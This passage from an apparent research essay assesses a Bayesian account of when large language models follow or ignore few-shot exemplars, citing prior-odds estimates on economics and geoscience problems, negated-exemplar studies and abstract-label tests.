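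Under the Bayesian account, strong models seem to ignore exemplars on school mathematics because their prior odds on a sound method are so high that eight exemplars hardly change them. The account also predicts that the same models should respond to exemplars when their prior odds are weaker or the exemplars provide stronger evidence. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy on sentiment depended heavily on the exemplars.

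The scientific problems of Jang and colleagues are a harder test of the theory. Without exemplars, GPT-5.2 used a formula in all 600 economics traces, which suggests starting odds of at least about 200:1 in favor of a formula. With ten exemplars, the odds fell to roughly 4:1, a factor of almost 50. In geoscience they fell from 6:1 to about 2:1, a factor of 3. The odds shifted much more in the field where they started higher, so starting odds alone can't predict how far a model will follow its exemplars. The economics exemplars must have carried more weight, but the theory doesn't explain why.

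A strong model may also interpret its exemplars differently. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, the negated exemplars that misled small models hardly affected Qwen3.5 27B. These exemplars seem to reverse the labelling rule only if a model relies on words of praise. A model that handles negation correctly can treat them as ordinary examples of labelling a sentence by its meaning, so it has no reason to change its strategy. The larger model's steady accuracy therefore does not show that it ignored the exemplars.

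Abstract labels are a cleaner check, because only the exemplars show whether "1" means positive or negative. A model that ignored its exemplars would have scored at chance on that test, and large models did well on it in 2023. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 also used their exemplars well in the 2026 number-prediction test described earlier, provided they could reason first.
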